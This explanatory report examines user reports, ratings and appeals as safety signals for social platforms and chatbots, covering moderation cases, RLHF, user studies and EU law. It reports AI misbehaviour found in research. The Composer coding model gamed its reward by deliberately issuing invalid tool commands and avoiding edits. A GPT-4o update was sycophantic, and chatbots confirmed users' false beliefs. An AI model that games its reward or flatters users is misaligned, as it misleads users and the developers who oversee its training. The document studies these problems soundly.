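# User reports and feedback as a safety signal for deployed AI systems

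## What user reports, ratings and appeals are

People who use an online service, or are affected by it, can usually tell its operator when something has gone wrong. On a social media platform, they can report a post and appeal if the platform removes their content or leaves up content they reported. With a chatbot, they can rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Operators use this feedback to find harmful content and faulty software, and AI companies also use it to train their models. Social media platforms have collected such feedback since the 2000s, and most measurements of how well these channels work come from those platforms.

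### One video, two reports and an appeal

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend of the woman later said the video was AI-generated and used her likeness without her consent. The Oversight Board, which Instagram's owner Meta set up to review its moderation, describes what followed in its June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*.

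The day after the video was posted, an automated system that looks for harmful posts likely to go viral flagged it, but no moderator reviewed it. A few days later two users reported it for pornography, and no moderator reviewed those reports either. One of the users appealed to Meta, again without any human review, and then took the case to the Board. Meta's specialists examined the video only when the Board raised it. They decided that it broke no rule and restricted it to adults. The Board disagreed and, nine months after the video was posted, told Meta to remove it.

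Much of the disagreement was about who had reported the video. Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery requires some sign that the person shown did not consent, such as a report from that person. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself, but she had already closed her account. Meta does not rely on reports from ordinary third parties under this rule, because it cannot verify at scale that they speak for the person shown, and it fears false claims against images that adults shared willingly. The Board asked Meta to let users name trusted people who could report for them, and to add a separate reporting category for AI-generated sexualised impersonation. By September, Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) listed both requests as "assessing feasibility".

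Few complaints reach an outside body, but the earlier stages are typical. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes them. A post normally goes live within seconds, after a check against databases of known banned material. A user or a classifier (software that estimates whether content breaks a rule) may then flag it, and it joins a queue that other software sorts by likely harm or audience. The post often stays visible while it waits for review. A moderator then removes it or leaves it up, and someone may appeal the decision.

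### What each signal carries

A report, or flag, is a message from a person to a service that some content, account or AI output is harmful or breaks a rule. It identifies one item and usually gives a reason from a menu. Crawford and Gillespie compared these menus across the platforms of the time in *What is a flag for?* (2014). Vine, a short-video service, offered a single button and no reasons. YouTube offered menus and submenus, a field for the time in the video when the problem occurs, and 500 characters of free text. Even the fuller forms gave users little room to say how serious a problem was, and no way to mark a video as troubling but worth keeping.

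A menu can also lead users to file a well-founded complaint under the wrong rule. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, decided in September 2026, a Scottish councillor had reported a deepfake in which she appeared to excuse rape by refugees. She chose the category for bullying and harassment, a rule that gives public figures less protection than private people. No moderator reviewed her report. The Board found no breach of the bullying rule, but a majority ruled that Meta should remove the video as hate speech against refugees.

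A notice is a report of allegedly illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. An ordinary report may instead allege that content breaks the platform's own rules.

A rating is a quick verdict on an AI answer, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart. Users can give one with a single tap, but a thumbs down alone doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or a proper refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely satisfaction follows accuracy. In the experiment, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 questions with answers that were true, false or, for most participants, sometimes a refusal ("I am unable to answer that question"). Participants judged the false answers less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Refusals without an explanation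 scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. A short explanation raised that to 1.9 when refusals were rare, which was still below the score for false answers. These refusals were admissions of ignorance, so the experiment doesn't show how people rate a chatbot that declines a dangerous request.

Most users never press a feedback button, so companies look for implicit signals, which are behaviours they interpret as approval or disapproval. A programmer who keeps an AI-written edit has in effect approved it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such signals in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They sorted users' follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. Later in long conversations, more than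 half of users' messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. Some of the praise was a warning sign, because users were praising a model for complying with a harmful request.

An appeal is a request that a service reconsider its decision to remove, restrict, suspend or leave something up. EU law now requires most online platforms to accept appeals. Unlike the other signals, an appeal is about the service's own judgement. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that overturn the original decision. It excludes people who never learned of a decision or who gave up.

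The absence of a report is hard to interpret. Crawford and Gillespie point out that a viewer who does not flag a video may approve of it, not care, not know what the flag button is for, or be offended but still think the video should stay up. A view count includes all of these viewers without distinguishing between them.

### Four properties of a reporting channel

Four properties let us compare channels as different as a flag and a thumbs down. Coverage is the share of real harms that anyone reports. Precision is the share of reports that are justified. To see how the two differ, suppose a platform carries 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and users report 50 posts.

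| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 (true reports) | 80 (missed harms) | 100 |
| Harmless | 30 (false reports) | 9,870 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 20 out of 50, or 40%, and coverage is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The platform can calculate its precision by reviewing the reports it receives, but it will have almost no idea of its coverage unless someone examines a sample of the 9,950 posts that nobody reported.

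Engineers who build classifiers use the term "recall" for what this report calls coverage, and Ofcom notes that they often have to trade it against precision. The same measures apply to software that reads implicit signals. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, search whole conversations for feedback, it found about 36% of the messages that contained any, and about 61% of the messages it marked did contain feedback. Newer models may do better, but any feedback they miss is in addition to the displeasure that users never showed.

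Precision also depends on who judges the reports and what question they ask. Meta's specialists initially found no violation in the Instagram video, which made the two reports against it false, but the Board's reading made them true. The councillor's report would count as false if the only question were whether the video broke the bullying rule, and as true if the question were whether it should have stayed up.

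Response time is the time from a report to a decision on it. The measure means little if it includes reports that were closed without anyone making a decision. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* describes an earlier case in which a user reported an explicit AI-generated image resembling an Indian public figure. Meta's system closed the report automatically because no one had reviewed it within 48 hours, and then closed the appeal automatically too. If closed reports counted as decisions, this one would be recorded as a two-day response.

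The last property is resistance to manipulation. The most common attack is brigading, in which a group coordinates its reports or ratings to force an outcome. Crawford and Gillespie recount "Operation Smackdown", a campaign that bloggers launched in 2007 against pro-Muslim videos on YouTube and kept up until at least 2011. The organisers published step-by-step instructions for flagging a video as promoting terrorism, compiled playlists of targets, announced the day's target on Twitter and celebrated each removal.

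A service that guards against such campaigns may also lose honest reports. Meta is reluctant to accept a stranger's claim about consent, which protects adults who shared their own images from malicious claims but also excluded the one person known to have complained on behalf of a woman who no longer had an account.

### The flag as a justification

Crawford and Gillespie argue that flags serve both a practical and a rhetorical purpose for platforms. The practical purpose is to collect complaints from users, who act as volunteer regulators and sift through more material than a company's own staff could. The rhetorical purpose is to justify the platform's decisions, which has little to do with finding harm. A platform that removes a contested post can present itself as carrying out its community's wishes, and when it would rather keep the post, it can answer that flags are ambiguous and easy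 to abuse.

Their examples show how much discretion companies have in responding to user flags. Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing, a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. It restored the picture and apologised only after a public outcry. YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of the shooting of Neda, a young woman caught up in the 2009 protests in Iran, because it judged the footage newsworthy.

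Crawford and Gillespie also suggest that the flag's limited vocabulary may suit companies, since a vague complaint doesn't commit them to anything. They had no inside evidence of why companies designed flags this way, and they acknowledge that a service receiving a great many complaints may be able to handle only short ones. Their point about justification is better supported, and the Instagram case extends it, because Meta cited the lack of a report from the woman as a reason to leave the video up.

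As a remedy, they propose an "open backstage", where users could argue in public over a flagged item and the record would remain even if the item was removed. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell in 2015, agreed that flagging lets a platform pass responsibility for a deletion to the user who complained, but she doubted the remedy. She argued that people perform for an audience backstage too, and that endless procedure tends to drive away everyone except a tiny, unrepresentative group.

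### Finding faults and training models

One way an AI company can use a thumbs down is to detect faults. An engineer reads the conversation, works out what went wrong and decides whether to change anything. A mistaken thumbs down wastes only a few minutes, so a channel with poor precision can still be worth having if it occasionally exposes a serious fault. Poor coverage is a bigger problem, because nobody will investigate a harm that produced no signal.

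In training, ratings help define what the model is optimized towards, usually without anyone asking why a particular user gave a particular rating. Careless ratings largely cancel out over millions of responses, but a leaning that many users share shifts the model towards it.

OpenAI has used thumbs data for evaluation and training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before a release, it runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings with those for the old version. In April 2025, it also used thumbs data as a training signal for a GPT-4o update. It soon withdrew the update for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

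### How ratings change a model's behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The outline below follows the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and starts from a language model that can already follow instructions.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, higher for answers that people would probably approve of.
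3. The language model writes new answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores each of them.
4. An algorithm adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

The link between choices and scores in step 2 is usually a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

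P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. With a small change, the reward model can learn from thumbs ratings on single answers by predicting the chance of a thumbs up. In both cases, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* stresses, a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty and everything else people care about in an answer.

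Companies often combine several such scores. OpenAI considers correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and notes that their relative weights shape the resulting model. What users like can conflict with the other criteria. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a system that answered every question, half of them falsely, received an average satisfaction score of 3.38. A version that replaced one true and one false answer with refusals that included an explanation received 3.21. The difference is small and barely statistically significant, but training that rewarded only satisfaction would push a model towards guessing.

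Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two examples from Composer, a model built by the makers of the AI coding tool Cursor, who retrain it on customers' behaviour as often as every five hours. They convert customers' responses into a reward, part of which depends on the edits that Composer makes. At first they discarded any case in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands therefore carried no penalty, and Composer learned to issue them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

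In the other example, the model's behaviour looked more like politeness. Composer was not penalised for code it had not written, so training favoured clarifying questions over risky edits, and the rate of editing began to fall. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real customers are involved than in a simulated test, because a model that scores better on what users want is a better model. That holds only if the reward captures what users want, and here it did not. The engineers caught the decline through their own monitoring and rewrote the reward.

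## Which harms users report and which they do not

Users report a harm only if they notice it, judge it to be wrong, find a way to report it and think reporting is worth the trouble. Some drop out at each step, and if half got past each one, only about 6% would report the harm. Users almost never notice some kinds of harm, so a better reporting form would do little to get those reported.

### Noticing the harm

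When a chatbot gives a bad answer, most users show no sign of having noticed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Potts and Sudhof had a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, mark where ChatGPT had failed the user and whether the user had shown any sign of the failure. It marked failures in 63% of the conversations. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. Most often the user just left. In another pattern, which they call the confidence trap, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

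A failure here means any answer that let the user down, which is much broader than harm. The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In nearly two thirds of them, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. These models failed much less often, and most of their failures again counted as invisible. But no user was there to react, so this part of the study can't show whether people are more likely to notice a failure today.

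According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled, who push back and refine their requests. An operator that counts complaints will therefore hear disproportionately from people who are already good at catching mistakes. Surveys have a similar weakness. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most users of generative AI recalled a good experience and most recalled no bad one, which could mean that little went wrong or that they missed what did.

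### Judging it to be wrong

On social media, users can usually see the offending post and have to decide whether it is bad enough to flag. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had recently flagged a post. The interviewees relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few had consulted the platform's rules. After deciding to flag a post, they looked through the menu for the category closest to their objection.

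This lowers the precision of honest reports, since a post can offend a reasonable person without breaking any rule. It also keeps some users from reporting. One woman believed that a post calling a sexual assault victim a liar should come down, but she didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Friends sometimes influence the decision to report. Several participants had flagged posts at someone else's request. Most looked at the post first and decided for themselves, but one said he might flag it without checking.

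### Finding the form and filling it in

Only one of the 25 had learned about flagging from a platform's policies. Others had watched friends do it, come across the button while exploring the site, or heard about it at school, where a history teacher encouraged one of them to flag racist content.

Chatbot users also have trouble finding ways to give feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 generative AI products and features, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several tools from eBay, which collaborated on the study. They found feedback tools that were hard to discover and used unclear terms. They included only products that asked for feedback, so the typical product may well be worse.

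Shim and Jhaver (2025), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, tested what a better form would change. In May 2024 they showed 2,936 US adults seven posts that broke common platform rules, including one that recommended drinking bleach against COVID-19. Each person picked a post and reported it through one of 54 mock forms. The forms combined four features:

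- a menu of violations (none, a simple one, or one with subcategories)
- posting guidelines (none, brief ones, or brief ones with examples)
- a text box for explaining the problem (present or absent)
- a closing message about who would review the report (a human, a bot, or no information).

Respondents then rated the form on seven-point scales. Guidelines raised transparency (how well people felt they could see into the review process) from 5.15 to 5.33 when brief and to 5.44 when they included examples. The text box had a larger effect, raising voice (how fully people felt they could express their objections) from 4.94 to 5.67, but it also made the form feel slightly more demanding. A menu helped people feel heard only when there was no text box. Whether the reviewer was a human or a bot made no significant difference.

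None of these features changed how likely people said they were to use such a form. Shim and Jhaver also skipped the earlier steps by choosing obviously bad posts and asking everyone to report one. A text box may well give moderators better information, but these results give little reason to expect more reports.

### Expecting a result

Few of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed knew what happens after they flag a post, so they came up with their own theories. Some thought software makes every decision, while others imagined staff investigating each post. One participant "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would go viral, attract more flags and be reviewed faster. Another suspected that Twitter hid an account from anyone who flagged it, so she couldn't tell whether her report had achieved anything.

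Participants were most frustrated when platforms did nothing. Platforms had promised two of them to remove a post, but it was still up about a week later. Some participants had started to save their effort for posts they expected the platform to remove. Even so, many described flagging as a right or a shared duty, and one compared it to picking up litter. All the participants had flagged something within the past month, so the interviews probably understate how many people give up on flagging when platforms don't respond.

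*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) found similar frustration among users of AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. A few interviewees had tried to report harmful experiences and were met with deflection, blame or silence. One had encountered harmful behaviour on several platforms and felt dismissed by official support, community forums and the developers.

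A company that looks only at its own feedback form will miss complaints that users post elsewhere. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) found Reddit users discussing delusions and addiction that they attributed to ChatGPT, as well as its tendency to blame users for its own limitations.

### Who reports, and on whose behalf

People who report can differ sharply from the public. Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (*Bystanders and Reporters*, 2026) surveyed 699 people who had reported potentially illegal content to REspect!, a German organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise under the Digital Services Act, and compared them with 1,353 members of the German public. The reporters were markedly more left-leaning and more willing to restrict speech to prevent harm. In the past year, 84% of the reporters had signed a petition and half had attended a protest.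 Many had turned to REspect! because they thought the platforms' own reporting tools achieved nothing.

Few people report content to outside organisations. An earlier German survey that Quint and colleagues cite found that 34% of the population had reported content to a platform, but only about 5% to a third party. Between 5% and 11% of reporters in a given month also agree to answer a survey, and they may be the most motivated. The results therefore don't describe everyone who flags content. They do show how a channel can receive few reports of harms that its regular users rarely see or don't mind.

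These reporters often acted for other people. In 39% of cases, the content they reported targeted a group they did not belong to, and in 18% it targeted them personally. Strangers can see a public post and object on behalf of the person it harms, but a chatbot conversation usually has only one human reader.

### Harms outside the user's view

Users may not see the harm an AI agent causes, because agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or editing files, can act while the user is doing something else. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases in which control returns to the user only after a consequential action has begun or finished. Users who discover the damage can still report it, though too late to prevent it, but they can't report an action they never learn about.

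In other cases the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. One example in the taxonomy is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that has reproduced open-source code without crediting its authors or mentioning the licence. The programmer who asked for the code may be happy with it, and the original authors have no reason to know it was copied. In another example, a bot built on GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for a week before anyone noticed. Readers who took it for a person upvoted its comments, which counted in its favour.

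Relatives and others close to a user may notice a harm that the user cannot, but a thumbs-down button inside the user's account is of no use to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) drew on 185 reports and used a separate questionnaire for second-hand accounts from parents, siblings, partners and others. The questionnaire asked whether the affected person had described the AI as conscious or alive, and whether they had withdrawn from other people. The study also coded deaths by suicide, which only someone else can report.

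### False beliefs and welcome answers

The best evidence on harms that users don't recognise comes from Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations that could leave people "situationally disempowered". By this they mean that a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

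- **Beliefs:** Claude confirms or fails to challenge a doubtful belief, such as a user's conviction that intelligence agencies are watching them.
- **Values:** The user hands moral judgements over to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Actions:** The user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote word for word.

To compare these conversations with users' ratings, Sharma and colleagues took 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked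 for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

When the researchers compared the grades with human labels, more than 95% were within one level of the human's choice, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. The method is accurate enough for comparing large groups, but not for trusting the grade of any one conversation.

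| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated interactions |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of value judgements that were not the user's own | Lower |
| Signs of actions that went against the user's values | Lower |

The difference between beliefs and actions arises because the signs of a distorted action often included regret, while the signs of a false belief were closer to gratitude. Users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most went on believing.

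The split in ratings therefore follows partly from the definitions, since users who express regret will tend to choose a thumbs down and users who express thanks a thumbs up. It is still informative about ratings as a feedback channel, because it shows that they followed what users had realised when they rated, which can be quite different from what had happened to them.

Some of these answers could also harm people outside the conversation. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the subject was most often another person's state of mind, as when Claude declared that someone was clearly a narcissist. That person cannot rate or correct the answer.

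Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, and someone who regrets a message the following week may never tell Claude about it.

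### How much the ratings show

These results do not prove that people prefer chatbots that mislead them. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of some useful part that had nothing to do with the distortion. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. And a conversation with the potential for distortion may have done no harm, because asking for firm advice and following it is often sensible.

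An alternative explanation is that people who discuss relationships or health rate conversations more generously than people who ask about code. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain, which makes this less likely. Still, users choose whether to rate conversations, and those who do may differ from other users in ways the data don't show.

The study more firmly supports the more modest conclusion that a low thumbs-up rate is a poor way to find these conversations. Users rated them better than average, when the ratings should have been worse if users had found the distortion obvious and unpleasant.

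The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion grew over the period, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have given people fewer basic errors to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the feedback. The measured share could then rise without any increase in harm.

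### A test of a preference model

Companies do not usually train directly on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each.

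They used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. The result depends more on the preference model as N grows, so the share of disempowering answers among the winners would rise with N if the model favoured them and fall if it penalised them. The share barely changed, so the preference model did not favour these answers as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it did not penalise them either.

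The distinction can be fine. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both answers tell the user to eat first and then return to the report. The one that gives firm instructions scored 0.838, while the one that hands the decision back to the user scored −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the preference model predicts that about 73% of people would choose the firm answer. They might prefer it because the user had asked Claude to decide.

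The model that graded the answers was also inconsistent. It sometimes gave different grades to two answers with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Because of this and the artificial prompts, the test is a weak guide to how often a preference model would favour harmful answers in ordinary use.

### The comparison with drug side effects

Missing reports have been a problem in medicine for decades, and researchers have measured it. Many countries run spontaneous reporting systems, to which doctors and others can send suspected side effects. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had used intensive methods to find side effects and then checked how many had been reported to such a system. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94% (6% coverage, in this report's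 terms), and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Severity increased reporting less than one might expect. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an extreme case from Canada, where the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction that doctors could hardly have missed. But results vary widely. In one Australian hospital study of severe skin reactions, 71.6% of cases were reported.

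The comparison between doctors and users holds best for what happens after they notice a harm. A doctor may see a harm and still not report it, like a user who thinks that a platform will ignore a flag. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) was intended to update an earlier review by the same research group. That earlier review found that under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. This is a good reason to doubt that people will report harms simply because they are serious.

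The 94% figure itself does not apply to chatbots. Hazell and Shakir's studies largely concern trained professionals looking for physical reactions, and many predate online reporting. Rating an answer takes far less effort than filing a medical report, although few people do even that (at Meta, the rate of heart reactions was about 0.1%). Counting the missing reports would also require an agreed definition of a chatbot harm, and there isn't one.

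A user who believes a false answer may be pleased with it and give it a thumbs up, and there may be nobody else to notice the error. With a drug, a doctor can recognise a side effect such as a rash even if the patient is pleased with the treatment. Statistical methods can correct for some missing reports, but a thumbs up for a false answer also gives the operator misleading feedback.

Unlike drug regulators, chatbot companies often hold a record of the whole interaction. They can look for harm in conversations that nobody complained about, as Sharma and colleagues did with their sample of 1.5 million, without waiting for users to recognise it. This search still misses whatever happens after the user closes the chat.

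## How platforms sort reports and how long they take

Large platforms receive far more reports than their moderators can read, so software ranks the reports, and some never reach a person. Two people who report equally serious posts can therefore wait very different lengths of time, depending on which form they used, what language the post is in and how many other reports came in that day.

### From the button to the reply

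At intake, the platform records which item the report concerns, who sent it and which rule or law it cites. Different complaints can require different forms. On X, formerly Twitter, users can report non-consensual nudity from the menu on a post, but *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that this menu had no option for copyright. Users had to find a separate form for copyright complaints.

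The platform can then merge reports about the same item, so a moderator decides only once. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in the EU, covering 30,128 separate items, according to Social Media Today. That is nearly two reports per item. Copies of a post are harder to deal with. In a trial before their main experiment, Li and colleagues posted the same image twice on X and reported one copy. X removed only that copy, even when the same account had posted both. Platforms can find identical copies by comparing hashes, digital fingerprints computed from each file, but this may miss edited copies.

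Next, software estimates how urgent each item is. A simple score could multiply the chance that the item breaks a rule by the severity of the harm and by the number of people likely to see it in the next hour. The figures below are invented.

| Reported item | Chance of violation | Severity | Expected views | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence | 0.3 | 50 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Spam | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
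| Intimate image | 0.5 | 50 | 7 | 175 |

The threat goes first because, although it is probably harmless, the harm would be serious if it were real. The intimate image goes last because few people will see it. The number of viewers is a poor way to rank such images, since the person shown may worry more about whether a colleague or relative sees the image than about how many people do.

Platforms handle some items without a moderator. X's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers an earlier April-to-September period, describes models that look for rule-breaking posts. X acts automatically on some of the posts they find, if the model has been accurate enough in the past, and sends the rest to reviewers. At TikTok, automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reported. Most of that work doesn't begin with a user report,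 since TikTok said it took down 96.3% of the content it removed before any user reported it.

The remaining items wait for someone who can judge them, which often means someone who reads the language. A platform with short queues overall can therefore still have a long one for a language that few of its moderators read. X listed 1,275 moderators in its report, of whom 1,117 were proficient in English and 69 in German, but only one each in Italian and Bulgarian. A few more had Italian or Bulgarian as a second language.

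Reviewers at X first check a post against the company's own rules. If they find no violation that calls for removing it worldwide, they consider whether it is illegal under local law. When the answer isn't obvious, they can ask for a second or third opinion, then pass the case to policy or legal specialists, who can consult X's lawyers. A post that someone reported as a crime may therefore come down as a breach of X's rules, and X's statistics will then count it as a rule breach.

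Finally, the platform carries out the decision and tells the person who reported the post what it decided. Users often complain that they never hear back, and EU law requires platforms to notify them.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 16 of the DSA requires hosting services, a category that includes social media platforms, to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The reporting form must be electronic and easy to use, and it must let people provide:

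- an explanation of why they think the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- their name and email address, except when they report child sexual abuse offences
- a statement that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The service must confirm receipt and then tell the person what it decided, how to challenge the decision and whether it used automated means. It must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but Article 16 sets no deadline in hours or days.

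A notice can also affect the service's legal liability. EU law generally protects hosting services from liability for illegal content they don't know about. If a notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the service is treated as knowing about the content and may lose that protection unless it acts quickly. An ordinary report that a post breaks the platform's own rules doesn't have the same legal effect.

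Many services do not reply to reports adequately. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* compared the independent audits that the largest platforms must undergo. The duty to notify people promptly and explain their options received more negative opinions than any other. It got a negative opinion in 43% of the audit reports and a positive opinion with comments in another 19%.

Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that are independent of the platforms and have proven expertise in illegal content. A national regulator grants the status and can suspend a flagger whose notices are often inaccurate. Trusted flaggers must publish an annual report on their notices.

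Point de Contact, a French association, received 122,317 reports from the public in 2025 and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal, or about 37 for every 100 reports, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). The association thus does much of the sorting before it notifies a platform. It sent 29,640 notifications, and services removed 28,800 items, or 97%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact Transparency Report 2025*. The removal rate was 99.88% for child protection but 64% for non-consensual intimate images. Part of the gap may exist because a moderator usually can't tell from an image whether the adult in it agreed to its publication.

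Ordinary users can get much worse results from the same platforms. In 2025, digiQ, a group that monitors hate speech, reported illegal content through channels for expert organisations, and platforms removed over 85% of it, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. When digiQ used Article 16 notices, which any user can submit, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess them. TikTok took a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, including incitement to violence. digiQ decided for itself what was illegal, and TikTok may have disagreed in some cases. Many notices received no assessment, and if the medians leave those out, the typical wait was longer than they suggest.

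### A ten-day surge

Long delays can build up when reports arrive even slightly faster than moderators can review them. Suppose a platform receives 12,000 reports a day during a surge and its moderators can review 10,000. The backlog grows by 2,000 a day and reaches 20,000 after ten days. A new report at the back of the queue will then wait two days.

Delays continue after the surge ends because moderators still have a backlog to clear. If the platform then receives 9,000 reports a day, moderators reduce the backlog by 1,000 a day and clear it in 20 days. If it receives 10,000 a day, the backlog does not shrink.

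When moderators review urgent reports first, ordinary reports wait longer. Suppose that 30% of reports are urgent. Moderators review all 3,600 urgent reports each day without delay, which leaves time for only 6,400 of the 8,400 ordinary ones. By the tenth day, a new ordinary report will wait about three days. The median wait for all reports made during the surge is only about 21 hours, because urgent reports had no wait and early ordinary reports had a short one. A platform could accurately publish that median even though thousands of people waited three times as long.

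Merging duplicates could prevent the backlog. If users duplicated reports as often as they did for hate speech on TikTok, 12,000 reports would cover about 6,400 items, well within the moderators' capacity.

A platform can also shorten its queue by closing reports unread, as Meta did with the report about the Indian public figure after 48 hours. In this example, the first ordinary reports would expire on the ninth day. The backlog would level off at 16,800, and the platform would close about 2,000 reports a day without a decision.

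### The first harmonised reports

The DSA requires platforms to publish figures on notices, and until recently each platform chose its own format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports on a common template, due at the end of February 2026. The largest platforms' reports cover the second half of 2025. Platforms must state how many notices they received, what they did about them and how long it took, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

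The number of notices varies widely between platforms. Automattic listed 120 for its blogging platform Tumblr, including 38 for hate speech and 26 for terrorism, and said it had never used automated means to handle them. TikTok received more than 470 times as many for hate speech alone, and its median time to act on those was 3.05 hours.

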